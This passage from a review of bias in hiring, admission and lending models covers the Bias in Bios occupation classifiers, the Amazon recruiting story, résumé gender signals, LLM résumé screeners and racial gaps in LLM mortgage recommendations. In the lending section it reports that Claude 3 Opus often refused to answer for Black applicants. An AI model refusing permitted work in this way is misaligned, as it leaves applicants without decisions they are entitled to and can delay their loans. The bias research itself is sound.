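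A link between style and income learned before 2023 is therefore no longer reliable. A model based on it would tend to overestimate the income of applicants who rely heavily on AI, which poorer applicants do somewhat more often. A university that used the model to find disadvantaged students could miss some of them. Newer essays may still reveal class, because some differences in style remain and a model trained on recent essays could learn them.

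Chatbots may have weakened the link between essay topics and family income less than the link between style and income. An applicant can ask a chatbot to correct commas, but the job, tutoring programme or research project in the essay still has to come from the applicant's life, unless the chatbot invents it. None of these studies repeated the 2016 analysis of topics and income on recent essays to test this.

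AI use can also become a proxy. Heavy use is a very weak sign of low income in the engineering data, where it would predict fee waivers with an AUC of only 0.52. It is a stronger sign of nationality in the master's program, where GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. That difference gives an AUC of 0.65. A model trained on recent decisions could reproduce the officers' distrust of AI-like prose and lower the scores of international applicants as a group, even without a nationality column.

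## Job biographies, résumés and gender

Withholding gender from the admission models hardly changed the share of women among the college applicants they ranked highest. Gender is likely to matter more in hiring, because many occupations employ mostly men or mostly women. A model that predicts someone's occupation or suitability for a job can therefore use gender as a clue to the label.

### Predicting an occupation from a biography

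De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 short online biographies by searching an archive of web pages for lines that began with a name and a phrase such as "is a registered nurse". This first sentence supplied the label, one of 28 occupations, which the models had to predict from the rest of the biography. Professors were the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. Biographies usually refer to their subject in the third person, so the researchers could infer gender from the pronouns.

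The label comes from the biography itself, so a recruiter's prejudice can't distort it as it can a record of who got an interview. However, the task covers only a small part of recruiting, since it tests whether a model recognises that someone is a surgeon but not whether it can identify a good surgeon.

The researchers compared three ways to represent the text. The simplest used a column for each word to record whether it appeared in a biography. The second averaged the pretrained embeddings of all the biography's words. With each of these two representations, the researchers trained a logistic regression for each occupation. The third used a neural network that started from the same embeddings, processed the words in order and learned how much weight to give each one.

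For each occupation, the equal opportunity gap is women's true positive rate minus men's, so a negative gap means that the model misses a larger share of the women. The model based on word columns recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Across the 28 occupations, the gap was closely related to women's share of the biographies. Models tended to miss a larger share of whichever gender was in the minority in an occupation.

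The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" and trained the models again.

| Representation | Correlation between gap and women's share, all words | Same correlation, names and pronouns deleted | Accuracy of predicting gender after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word columns | 0.85 | 0.74 | 65.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | not reported |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 68.2% |

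Deletion made the gaps smaller and left accuracy roughly unchanged, though some occupations still had very large gaps. The correlations understate the improvement because they measure how consistently the gap follows women's share of an occupation, not how large the gap is. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its size, the correlation would stay the same.

To measure how much gender information remained, the researchers used a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time and knowing a person's occupation would not help. The words that best predicted gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". The neural network that predicted occupations gave more weight to "women" after the deletion than before, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns.

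Men and women may also specialise in different areas of the same occupation, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, and this may explain some of the remaining gap. If female surgeons describe work that resembles a physician's more often than male surgeons do, a model will misclassify them as physicians more often, even if it ignores gender.

To avoid this problem, the researchers changed only the gender words in the test biographies. They removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles, so that "she" became "he". This changed 5.5% of the predictions by the model with word columns, 4.6% of those by the neural network and 12.2% of those by the model based on averaged embeddings. Of the female rappers whom the model with word columns classified correctly only after the swap, 14.7% had originally been assigned the occupation "model". For men, the most common error that the swap corrected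 was classifying a paralegal as an attorney.

Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, found the gaps in BERT, a newer model, as well. The method that reduced them most lowered BERT's accuracy from 79.6% to 76.1%.

### How a gap compounds an imbalance

A gap in true positive rates changes the make-up of the group that a model selects. Let π be women's share of the qualified candidates, and let T_w and T_m be the shares of qualified women and qualified men that the model finds. Out of N qualified candidates, it finds NπT_w women and N(1 − π)T_m men. Women's share of the qualified people it selects is therefore

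πT_w / [πT_w + (1 − π)T_m].

The effect is easier to see in the ratio of women to men:

women / men = [π / (1 − π)] × [T_w / T_m]

If a model finds a smaller share of the qualified women than of the qualified men, women make up a smaller share of the qualified candidates it finds than of all qualified candidates. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding when women were already the minority.

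Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, or 146 of every 1,000. The model would recognise about 80 of those 146 women and 606 of the 854 men as surgeons, so women would make up only 11.6% of the recognised surgeons.

This calculation leaves out false positives. An employer who relied on the model would also see people it had wrongly labelled as surgeons. If the model associates surgery with men, these people will probably be mostly men too, and women's share of the whole list will be even lower.

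The effect can grow if the people selected in one round become the candidates for the next. If the surgeon model's two rates stayed the same, women's share would fall from 14.6% to about 4.4% after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the gap also widened as women became rarer. The share keeps falling only if each round produces new errors, for example because a different model makes the selection or a new generation of candidates has replaced the old one. Running the same model again on the same biographies would not lower the share further, because everyone it accepted the first time would pass again. New candidates from outside the selected group would slow the decline.

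### What Reuters reported about Amazon's tool

The best-known case of gender bias in a hiring model comes from a single Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which was based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

According to these people, an Amazon team began building the tool in 2014. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, which learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés that people, mostly men, had submitted to Amazon over ten years. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

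By 2015, Amazon had realised that its résumé-screening tool was not gender-neutral for software development and other technical jobs. The tool penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. One source said it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the tool neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team behind the tool by early 2017.

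Retellings often change or add to this account in three respects:

- **The reason for closing the project.** Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the decision to the risk of further discrimination. Dastin's sources said that executives had lost hope for the project. They also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and returned results almost at random.
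- **How Amazon used the tool.** The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.
- **What the models learned from.** Later papers often say that the tool learned from past hiring decisions. The Reuters story mentions only patterns in submitted résumés and does not say what outcome the models predicted. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman suggests that few existing Amazon engineers had attended the two women's colleges, but presents this as a presumption.

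What went wrong with Amazon's tool depends on the label it was trained on. If Amazon had hired equal shares of its male and female applicants, a model trained to predict hiring would have had no general reason to penalise "women's", however few women had applied. A model that instead looked for résumés resembling earlier ones might have penalised the word simply because it was rare. If the label was a hiring decision and recruiters had favoured men, the tool would be an example of label bias. The story does not contain enough detail to choose between these explanations.

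### Gender in real résumés

For *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) had access to about 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms. The records included each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the firm called them back.

Men and women may apply for different jobs, which would make gender easy to predict from their skills. To reduce this effect, the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same level of degree, the same field of study, similar experience and similar skills. This left 348,000 résumés. They then deleted more and more of the text and measured how well a model could still predict gender.

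| Deleted from the résumés | Model | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | TF-IDF | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | TF-IDF | 0.78 |
| The above and gendered words, such as "waitress" | TF-IDF | 0.75 |
| The above and hobbies | TF-IDF | 0.75 |
| The same text | BigBird | 0.82 |
| The above and the 1,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.78 |
| The above and the 10,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.72 |
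| The above and the 20,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.64 |
| The above and the 40,000 most predictive terms | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird could still detect much of the information that the simpler model could no longer detect after the first deletions. An employer that tested its redaction with word counts would therefore underestimate how much a language model could still infer.

Deleting hobbies made almost no difference, although hobbies helped models identify gender almost perfectly in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. In that study, though, the researchers had added hobbies chosen to suggest a gender, such as baking pastries or following mixed martial arts. Real applicants' hobbies are probably less stereotypical, and many résumés list none.

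The most predictive terms for men included "eagle" and "scout", presumably from the rank of Eagle Scout, along with "forklift" and "sergeant". Those for women included "ballet", "skincare" and "wellesley", the name of a women's college. "Married" predicted that an applicant was a man. In an interview for Emory Business' *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race From Resumes* (2024), Parasurama said that references to parenthood were also among the best predictors for men. Mentioning a family can help a man's application but harm a woman's, so women have reason to leave it out.

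To measure how deleting text affects screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained another BigBird model to predict callbacks from the résumé and details of the job. They could delete text until the AUC for predicting gender fell to about 0.7 without making the callback predictions worse. Further deletion reduced accuracy, and the screening model was useless once gender was almost completely hidden.

These results may overstate both how well deleting terms hides gender and how much it harms screening performance. The researchers deleted terms only from the test résumés and did not retrain either model. A gender model trained on the shortened text might use signals that the original one did not use, so an AUC of 0.54 doesn't prove that the information was gone. A retrained screening model might also make better use of the remaining text.

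The lost accuracy is also hard to interpret because the label, a callback, is a recruiter's decision. If recruiters favoured men, some of the loss would come from the model no longer reproducing that preference. As with college admission, estimating how much would require a later outcome, such as job performance.

### Gender signals added by a chatbot

Applicants who use a chatbot to write a résumé may reveal their gender through words they did not choose. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with the same 40 names. Several language models then wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. Because the men's and women's names were paired with the same profiles, any systematic difference between their résumés came from how the models responded to the names.

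The researchers deleted the names from the résumés and converted gendered job titles to a common form. A logistic regression on word frequencies still predicted whether the deleted name was male or female, with an AUC of 0.90 for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.754 for Qwen3-8B. It could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54.

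Most of the gender signal came from a few words. All three models used "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", which the researchers had merged into one term, and Gemini tended to use "Profi". The choice among these words doesn't indicate a difference in ability. But a screening model trained on an employer's past decisions could learn to prefer "Profi" to "Fachkraft" if those decisions favoured men.

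This signal would be easier to remove than the one in Parasurama and Sedoc's résumés, because the regression for GPT-4o-mini used only about five terms on average. A chatbot might also add less of it if the applicant left their name out of the prompt. The study used only 30 profiles, and because the models wrote each résumé from scratch, it doesn't show how much gender information a chatbot adds when it edits an existing one.

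### Language models as screeners

Employers can also ask a language model to judge résumés without training it on their own records. In a common test, researchers change the signs of gender in a résumé, keep the qualifications the same and compare the model's answers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 13 models whether to invite fictitious candidates to a phone interview for real entry-level jobs in the United States. They gave each model 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman whose résumés differed only in the name. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also gave models the same résumé under different names, but asked about pay as well as hiring.

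In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) varied the names, titles, pronouns and descriptions in 2,484 anonymised résumés. Descriptions included "decisive" and "technical lead" in the male versions, and "empathetic" and "people manager" in the female versions. Five models estimated each candidate's salary, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with training in fairness.

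The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version in every combination of model and role. To find out why, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and combined male names and pronouns with female descriptions, and vice versa. *Small Changes, Big Impact* left out names and pronouns and tested how 18 models responded to different activities, volunteering and hobbies.

| Study | Signal | Model's task | Result |
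|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Invite to a phone interview | GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 percentage points; ten of 12 later models favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear difference |
| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Name | Hire, rate and recommend pay | Women more likely to be hired and rated more qualified, but with lower pay |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title and pronouns | Estimate salary | Higher for men in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter and one of four acting as a senior expert |
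| Keita and colleagues | Descriptions | Estimate salary | Higher with male descriptions in all eight cases, by 1.0% to 2.9% |
| *Small Changes, Big Impact* | Activities, volunteering and hobbies | Score each résumé separately | Male versions ranked higher in all four ethnic groups |
| *Small Changes, Big Impact* | Activities, volunteering and hobbies | Choose between a résumé and a neutral version | Male versions did better for Chinese and Caucasian candidates and worse for Malay and Indian candidates |

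Most of the effects are small. GPT-3.5 gave the man and the woman the same answer in about 95% of Gao and colleagues' pairs. A two-point difference would rarely decide one person's application, but it would affect many people if a large employer used the model for every vacancy.

### Why the results disagree

Results differ partly because researchers give models different tasks. A model can select women for interviews more often than men and still suggest lower pay for them. When asked for a salary estimate, the model may be predicting what such a person earns in a labour market where women earn less. That pay gap is less relevant to a yes-or-no decision about an interview. An employer who tested only one of these tasks could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

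The signals also differ in how much they reveal about the job. A name has no bearing on someone's ability, but a "technical lead" may well earn more than a "people manager". In Keita and colleagues' experiment, names and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap where they had a clear effect, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. The part due to descriptions would be evidence of bias only if the work described by the two sets of phrases deserved equal pay. Activities such as a robotics club may also be relevant to the job, although the ranking of groups in *Small Changes, Big Impact* was similar for occupations dominated by men and by women.

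The prompt can also change the result. Telling the models to base the salary on the name alone widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role, even though the models still received the whole résumé. Keita and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to a hiring prompt produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

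Gao and colleagues emphasise the age of the model. They suggest that developers' later training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, first reversed the preference for men and then reduced the preference for women. The timing is consistent with this, but GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in their sample. They also did not compare any model before and after this training, so other differences between the models could explain the changes.

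Other studies of interview and hiring decisions mostly agree with the results for the newer models. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an experiment by Rozado with 22 models and 70 professions found that nearly all the models favored women. Résumé scores sometimes depart from this pattern. In *FAIRE* (2025), gender differences were small and varied by model and profession. Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the scores of women's agriculture résumés by 0.10 points relative to the originals and lowered men's by 0.02.

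Experiments with identical qualifications also leave out part of what happens in real hiring. A screener could treat matched résumés equally and still select fewer women if it gave a lot of weight to years of experience and women had fewer of them. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, therefore built 60,800 résumés that follow the distribution of education, experience, names and places of residence in the US population. They split the indirect effect of gender or race on a résumé's score into two parts:

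indirect effect = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and experience, and the proxies are name and address. Their effects on the gender gap in scores can have opposite signs. If a model subtracted two points from women's scores for having less experience and added two for having female names, men's and women's average scores would be equal although both effects were present. Separating qualifications from proxies depends on a judgment about what the job requires. Experience counts as a qualification here, but a gap in employment may reflect time spent caring for children rather than a lack of skill.

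### Bias from the employer's table and from pretraining

The screening experiments used no employer's records, so any bias they found came from the language models or the instructions. A model trained on an employer's table can also learn bias from the past decisions recorded there. Parasurama and Sedoc distinguish these two sources because the remedies differ. They tested word embeddings from which other researchers had removed a "gender direction" to counter stereotypes learned from general text. A model using these embeddings predicted gender with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.68 for a model using ordinary embeddings. If recruiters had favoured men, a screening model could still learn from the callbacks to reward words associated with men.

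The word "married" shows how the sources can conflict. Parasurama expected an algorithm to treat it as feminine in most contexts, but it was more typical of men in the résumés. A pretrained embedding might therefore associate the word with women, while an employer's table would link it to men.

The two sources can also interact. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their neural network on biographies without pronouns, then tested it on biographies with them. It gave "she" more weight than a network trained with the pronouns did, probably because the pretrained embedding of "she" was similar to the embeddings of other words the network had learned to use as signs of gender. A developer who deletes gender words from the training data but not from new applications could therefore make the problem worse.

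To separate bias learned in pretraining from bias learned from its own table, an employer can test a language model on matched résumés before training it on the table. Repeating the test afterwards shows how the table changed the model's bias. The employer can also test a model that uses only word counts. That model has no pretraining, so any preference it shows for male versions must come from the table.

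The employer would need to repeat the first test whenever it switched models. GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' experiment, while GPT-5.4-mini, a later model from the same company, showed no clear preference. A new model could still learn any bias in the employer's past decisions from the same table.

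## Names, places and whole table rows read by language models

In several of the hiring experiments, a name alone changed a language model's answer. Names, cities and job titles are much more common in tables than long passages of writing. A conventional model can learn little from an entry that occurs only once or twice, but a language model may already have learned a lot about the same name or place from other text.

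### From a row to a sentence

To give a table to a language model, a developer writes each row out as text, a step called serialization. A row in a hypothetical mortgage table might contain these entries:

| Credit score | Income | Loan amount | City | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 715 | $82,000 | $310,000 | Stonecrest | Georgia |

A simple template turns the row into "The credit score is 715. The income is $82,000. The loan amount is $310,000. The city is Stonecrest. The state is Georgia." The developer adds a description of the task and can then use the text in two ways.

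One way to get a prediction from a language model is to ask for it. The developer reads the model's reply or compares the probabilities it assigns to the words "approve" and "deny". The developer can also include other rows with their labels in the prompt as examples, or fine-tune the model on the table, as in the housing-placement audit. Both steps are optional, so a model can make predictions without any training rows.

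The other is to convert each row's text to an embedding and train an ordinary classifier on the embeddings and labels. The classifier learns to predict the outcome from the table, but the language model determines which rows have similar embeddings.

### Associations from pretraining

Stonecrest is 92% Black. If only one applicant in the training table lives there, a model with a separate column for each city can learn almost nothing from the city's name. A language model may have learned about the city's population and house prices from news articles and census pages. Its embedding of the applicant's row may resemble those of rows from other mostly Black suburbs, and a classifier can then apply what it learned from those suburbs to Stonecrest.

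Ordinary categories also bring in associations when a language model processes them, because its training text uses words like "wife" in many sentences about families, work and money. A conventional model receives "wife" as an arbitrary code and learns its relation to income only from the table.

These associations can be useful, for example when a model recognises the name of an employer that rarely lays people off. But a developer can't find them by looking for correlations in the training table, because the model learned them from other data. A more direct test is to change a single entry in a row, as in the hiring experiments.

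### Mortgage applications with one line changed

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024; figures from the August 2025 version) ran this test on 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The researchers serialized each application as a list that included the loan amount, property value, income, debt and state. The public data lack credit scores, so they made three versions of each application, with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They labelled each version once as coming from a Black applicant and once as coming from a white applicant, which produced 6,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

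The model recommended denying about 13% of the applications labelled Black and 4% of the identical ones labelled white. It also suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Lenders would rarely state an applicant's race in a prompt, so the researchers repeated the test with names that more than 80% of survey respondents perceived as Black or as white. In a third version, they gave the city in each state with the highest or lowest share of Black residents.

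| Signal | Difference in denials | Difference in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City | 0.3 points (not significant) | 0.06 points |

The average for cities combines very different comparisons. In Georgia, the researchers compared Stonecrest with Alpharetta, which is 10% Black. In Montana, they compared a 1.2% Black city with a 0.6% Black one. A city can also affect a loan's risk for reasons unrelated to race, such as the local job market, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that names and cities may signal economic circumstances. But a lender using the model would charge the person in Stonecrest more whatever the reason.

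### Larger gaps for riskier loans

The gaps were larger for applicants with weaker finances. When race was stated, the researchers' regression implies a difference in denial rates of about 14 percentage points at a credit score of 640 and 3 points at 790. The difference in interest rates falls from about 0.49 to 0.21 percentage points over the same range. Both gaps were also wider for applicants with high debt relative to income or a large loan relative to the property's value.

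Part of the pattern in denials may be a ceiling effect, because the model approved nearly all strong applications, which left little room for a difference between groups. Interest rates have no such ceiling, so they are better evidence that the model penalised race more when an application was weak. For a borrower with a credit score of 654 and an average-sized loan of $334,000, the researchers estimate that the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

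They also gave the prompts with stated race to seven other models. A positive number in the table means a worse result for Black applicants.

| Model | Difference in denials | Difference in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.9 points | 0.47 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 8.3 points | 0.37 points |
| GPT-4 (2023) | −0.3 points (not significant) | 0.09 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
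| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.1 points | 0.19 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 points | 0.24 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 (approved everyone) | 0.07 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.3 points (not significant) | 0.24 points |

All eight models suggested higher rates for Black applicants. The gap did not shrink steadily as models improved, and was much larger in GPT-4 Turbo than in the earlier GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus often refused to answer when the applicant was Black, which could itself delay a loan. It gave a usable answer for only 74% of these applications, compared with nearly all of those from white applicants. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the gap in current ones. The researchers tested names and cities only on GPT-4 Turbo.

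### Instructions against bias

Bowen and colleagues then told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" in each decision. The gap in denials disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the gap in denials and 30% of the gap in rates.

In both tests, the prompt stated the applicant's race. A model told to avoid bias can easily disregard a line that begins with "Race", but it may not treat a name or city as racial information. The tests therefore don't show that telling a model to avoid bias works when the prompt contains only proxies for race.

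Later evidence on location is less encouraging. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on real mortgage applications in which the census tract signalled race. Three kinds of instruction against bias did not consistently reduce racial disparities, and some increased them. Across models, the instructions also widened the racial difference in how often the stated reason for a denial was "Other", which is hard for an applicant to contest. The instructions may have helped less because these models are smaller than GPT-4 Turbo or because the signal is different.

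### Real credit scores and later payments

Assigning the same credit scores to both groups isolates the effect of race but removes any real relation between race and credit history. To restore that relation, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. These records included borrowers' real credit scores and whether they later fell behind on payments.

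When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates that were 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers on average. After adjustment for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, the difference was 0.06 points and no longer statistically significant. When the prompt gave each borrower's actual race, the adjusted difference was 0.43 points. The model therefore inferred little about race from the structured features and the state, or made little use of what it inferred. Given the margin of error, the adjusted difference without race in the prompt could be as large as about 0.15 points, which is more than the effect of a name.

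Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, so the researchers conclude that charging Black borrowers more would not maximise profit. The evidence for similar rates is weak, because the published averages imply that only about 55 of the 1,000 borrowers were Black, and the difference between the two groups' rates has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The sample also includes only approved loans, which creates the same selection problem as in the Prosper data.

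### Standard tables and conventional models

*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, now an old model, with conventional models trained on the same tasks, which the mortgage study did not do. One task was to predict from the Adult census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table shows the share of actual high earners that each model identified.

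| Model | Women | Men | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 35.7% | 84.0% | 48.3 points |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples | 42.9% | 70.0% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 47.6% | 61.3% | 13.7 points |
| Random forest | 45.7% | 65.2% | 19.5 points |
| Neural network | 49.0% | 61.4% | 12.3 points |

Without examples, GPT-3.5 had no access to the training table, so the gap between its predictions for men and women reflects associations from pretraining. This gap was wider than the actual one. The reported rates imply that about 30% of the men and 13% of the women in the test set were high earners, but GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for 46% of the men and 6.5% of the women.

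Fine-tuning brought the gap close to those of the conventional models. The three cannot be ranked reliably, because the rates imply that the test set had only 42 high-earning women. The fine-tuned model's gap also varied considerably between runs. The paper's text gives this gap as 7.1 points, but the rates in its results table differ by 13.7.

When the prompt included no examples, deleting the sex column reduced GPT-3.5's gap between men and women from 48.3 to 27.3 points. The prompt still contained a "relationship" column with values such as "Husband" and "Wife", which can reveal a person's sex directly. Some of the remaining gap may come from real differences in occupation or working hours.

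On COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants, the result depended even more on the protected column. Among defendants who did not reoffend, GPT-3.5 classified a larger share of non-Black than Black defendants correctly. The gap was 33.4 percentage points with race in the prompt and 15.7 points without it. Conventional models that used the race column had gaps of about 20 points.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of the 50 examples, so that high earners appeared as low earners and vice versa. On the Adult table, this reduced the gap to 3.7 points, in women's favour. But the smaller gap came from much worse predictions, with accuracy falling from 90% to 68% for women and from 78% to 61% for men.

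### Choosing examples and instructions

Newer methods try to equalise predictions without such a loss. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, tested four on tables about income, credit and health insurance:

- A language model repeatedly rewrote an instruction about fairness, using feedback on how often men and women received positive predictions.
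- The researchers adjusted the numbers that represent part of the prompt inside the model, with a penalty for unequal predictions.
- The prompt included similar people of the same gender as examples, and the researchers varied the share with positive labels for each gender.
- The model made predictions for 40 people at a time, compared the rates for men and women, and changed some answers if the rates differed too much.

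They measured demographic parity as a ratio, dividing the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. These are some of their results on the Adult table:

| Model | Method | Accuracy, before → after | Parity ratio, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Rewritten instruction | 77% → 77% | 0.78 → 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Rewritten instruction | 79% → 78% | 0.51 → 0.95 |
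| Mistral 7B | Chosen examples | 83% → 80% | 0.36 → 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet | Changed answers | 79% → 73% | 0.50 → 0.98 |

For comparison, the researchers trained CatBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees, on 50 labelled rows with a fairness constraint. It had an accuracy of 76% and a parity ratio of 0.57. The unadjusted language models were at least as accurate, and some had more equal rates than CatBoost while others had less equal ones. This comparison favours language models, because 50 rows are very few for CatBoost and an organisation with thousands of past cases could train it on far more.

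The reported improvements are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected prompts and settings partly by their parity on the test data, and the results table shows only some of the successful results. On the health insurance table, letting the models change their answers worsened the parity ratio for both models tested.

The rewritten instruction for Llama 3 8B raised the parity ratio on the Adult table but lowered a similar ratio for error rates from 0.90 to 0.79. If about 30% of men and 13% of women are high earners, as in Liu and colleagues' test set, a perfectly accurate model would have a parity ratio of about 0.43, and a ratio near 1 would require wrong predictions.

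These methods also require each person's gender, at least while the developer is adjusting the prompt. They don't address cases where the developer has deleted the gender column and the model infers gender from other text. Cherepanova and colleagues also wrote simple instructions by hand, such as one to ignore sex, but found that none worked consistently across models.

### Predictions in another state

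Associations from pretraining could also make a model more accurate in a new place. A census table omits some factors that affect income, such as local wages. People with the same education and occupation may have different chances of a high income in two states, so P(Y ∣ X) changes. An embedding might supply some of the missing information.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested this idea on three census tasks in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). They trained models on data from one US state or territory and tested them on another, covering 7,650 combinations of task, training location and test location. The language model e5 converted each serialized row into 4,096 numbers, and a small neural network learned to predict the label from them. The researchers compared this network with many models that used the original columns, and with GPT-4o mini and TabPFN,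 the model from the inversion test described earlier.

They measured performance by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for positive and negative cases. For each task, they counted how often the network using embeddings scored highest, excluding combinations where the top two methods were within one point.

| Task | Network on embeddings came first | After fine-tuning on 32 rows from the new place |
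|---|---|---|
| High income | 85% | 86% |
| Same address as a year ago | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The researchers also examined the 500 combinations for each task in which P(Y ∣ X) changed most. The embeddings raised macro F1 by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for address compared with a neural network on the original columns, but lowered it for health insurance. Fine-tuning the small network on 32 labelled rows from the new place improved the insurance predictions by 5.4 points, but the average gain over all 2,550 insurance combinations was 1.2 points.

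Zeng and colleagues added embeddings of Wikipedia text about each state's economy. With fine-tuning, this improved predictions of health insurance but worsened predictions of address.

### When every row gets the same prediction

Embeddings did much worse in other tests. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained models on Californian census rows to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used 934 combinations of model type and settings, and trained each one both on the raw columns and on embeddings from four language models, including e5. They tested the trained models in California, Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas and Puerto Rico.

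Many models trained on embeddings collapsed, meaning they gave all or almost all rows the same prediction. The table shows how often this happened in two places at once. The models trained to handle difficult cases are neural networks that focus on the training rows with the largest errors. No setting in the table caused a collapse on the raw columns.

| Model type | Embeddings | Test locations | Collapsed in both |
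|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to handle difficult cases | e5 | California, Puerto Rico | 125 of 203 (62%) |
| Trained to handle difficult cases | Linq | California, Alabama | 37 of 203 (18%) |
| Neural network | e5 | California, Puerto Rico | 34 of 96 (35%) |
| Neural network | SFR | California, Puerto Rico | 33 of 96 (34%) |
| Neural network | Zeta | California, Puerto Rico | 31 of 96 (32%) |
| Neural network | Linq | California, Puerto Rico | 12 of 96 (13%) |

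In the Linq test with California and Alabama, 44% of the models collapsed in at least one state. Models also collapsed without embeddings. In one comparison of random forests, 26 collapsed on the raw columns and 11 on the embeddings.

The collapse may have come more from the neural network settings than from the information in the embeddings. Seven settings led to collapse with all four language models, and all seven used a learning rate of 0.01, the highest the researchers tried. The learning rate controls how much a network changes at each training step, and a rate that works for a few columns may be too high for an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

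### How collapse can look like robustness

Accuracy alone can hide a model's collapse to a single prediction, as on the Adult table in the inversion test. A model that predicts a low income for everyone appears to improve when moved from California, where it is 62% accurate, to Puerto Rico, where it is 89% accurate. A working network on e5 embeddings was 82% accurate in California and 90% accurate in Puerto Rico, where it beat the collapsed model by less than one point. The gap in Puerto Rico is larger in macro F1, which was 57% for the working network and would be about 47% for a collapsed one.

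Collapse can also make accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere look related when they are not. Researchers often plot each model's accuracy at home against its accuracy in the new place. If the points lie close to a line, a developer can predict a model's accuracy elsewhere from its accuracy at home. R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear relation.

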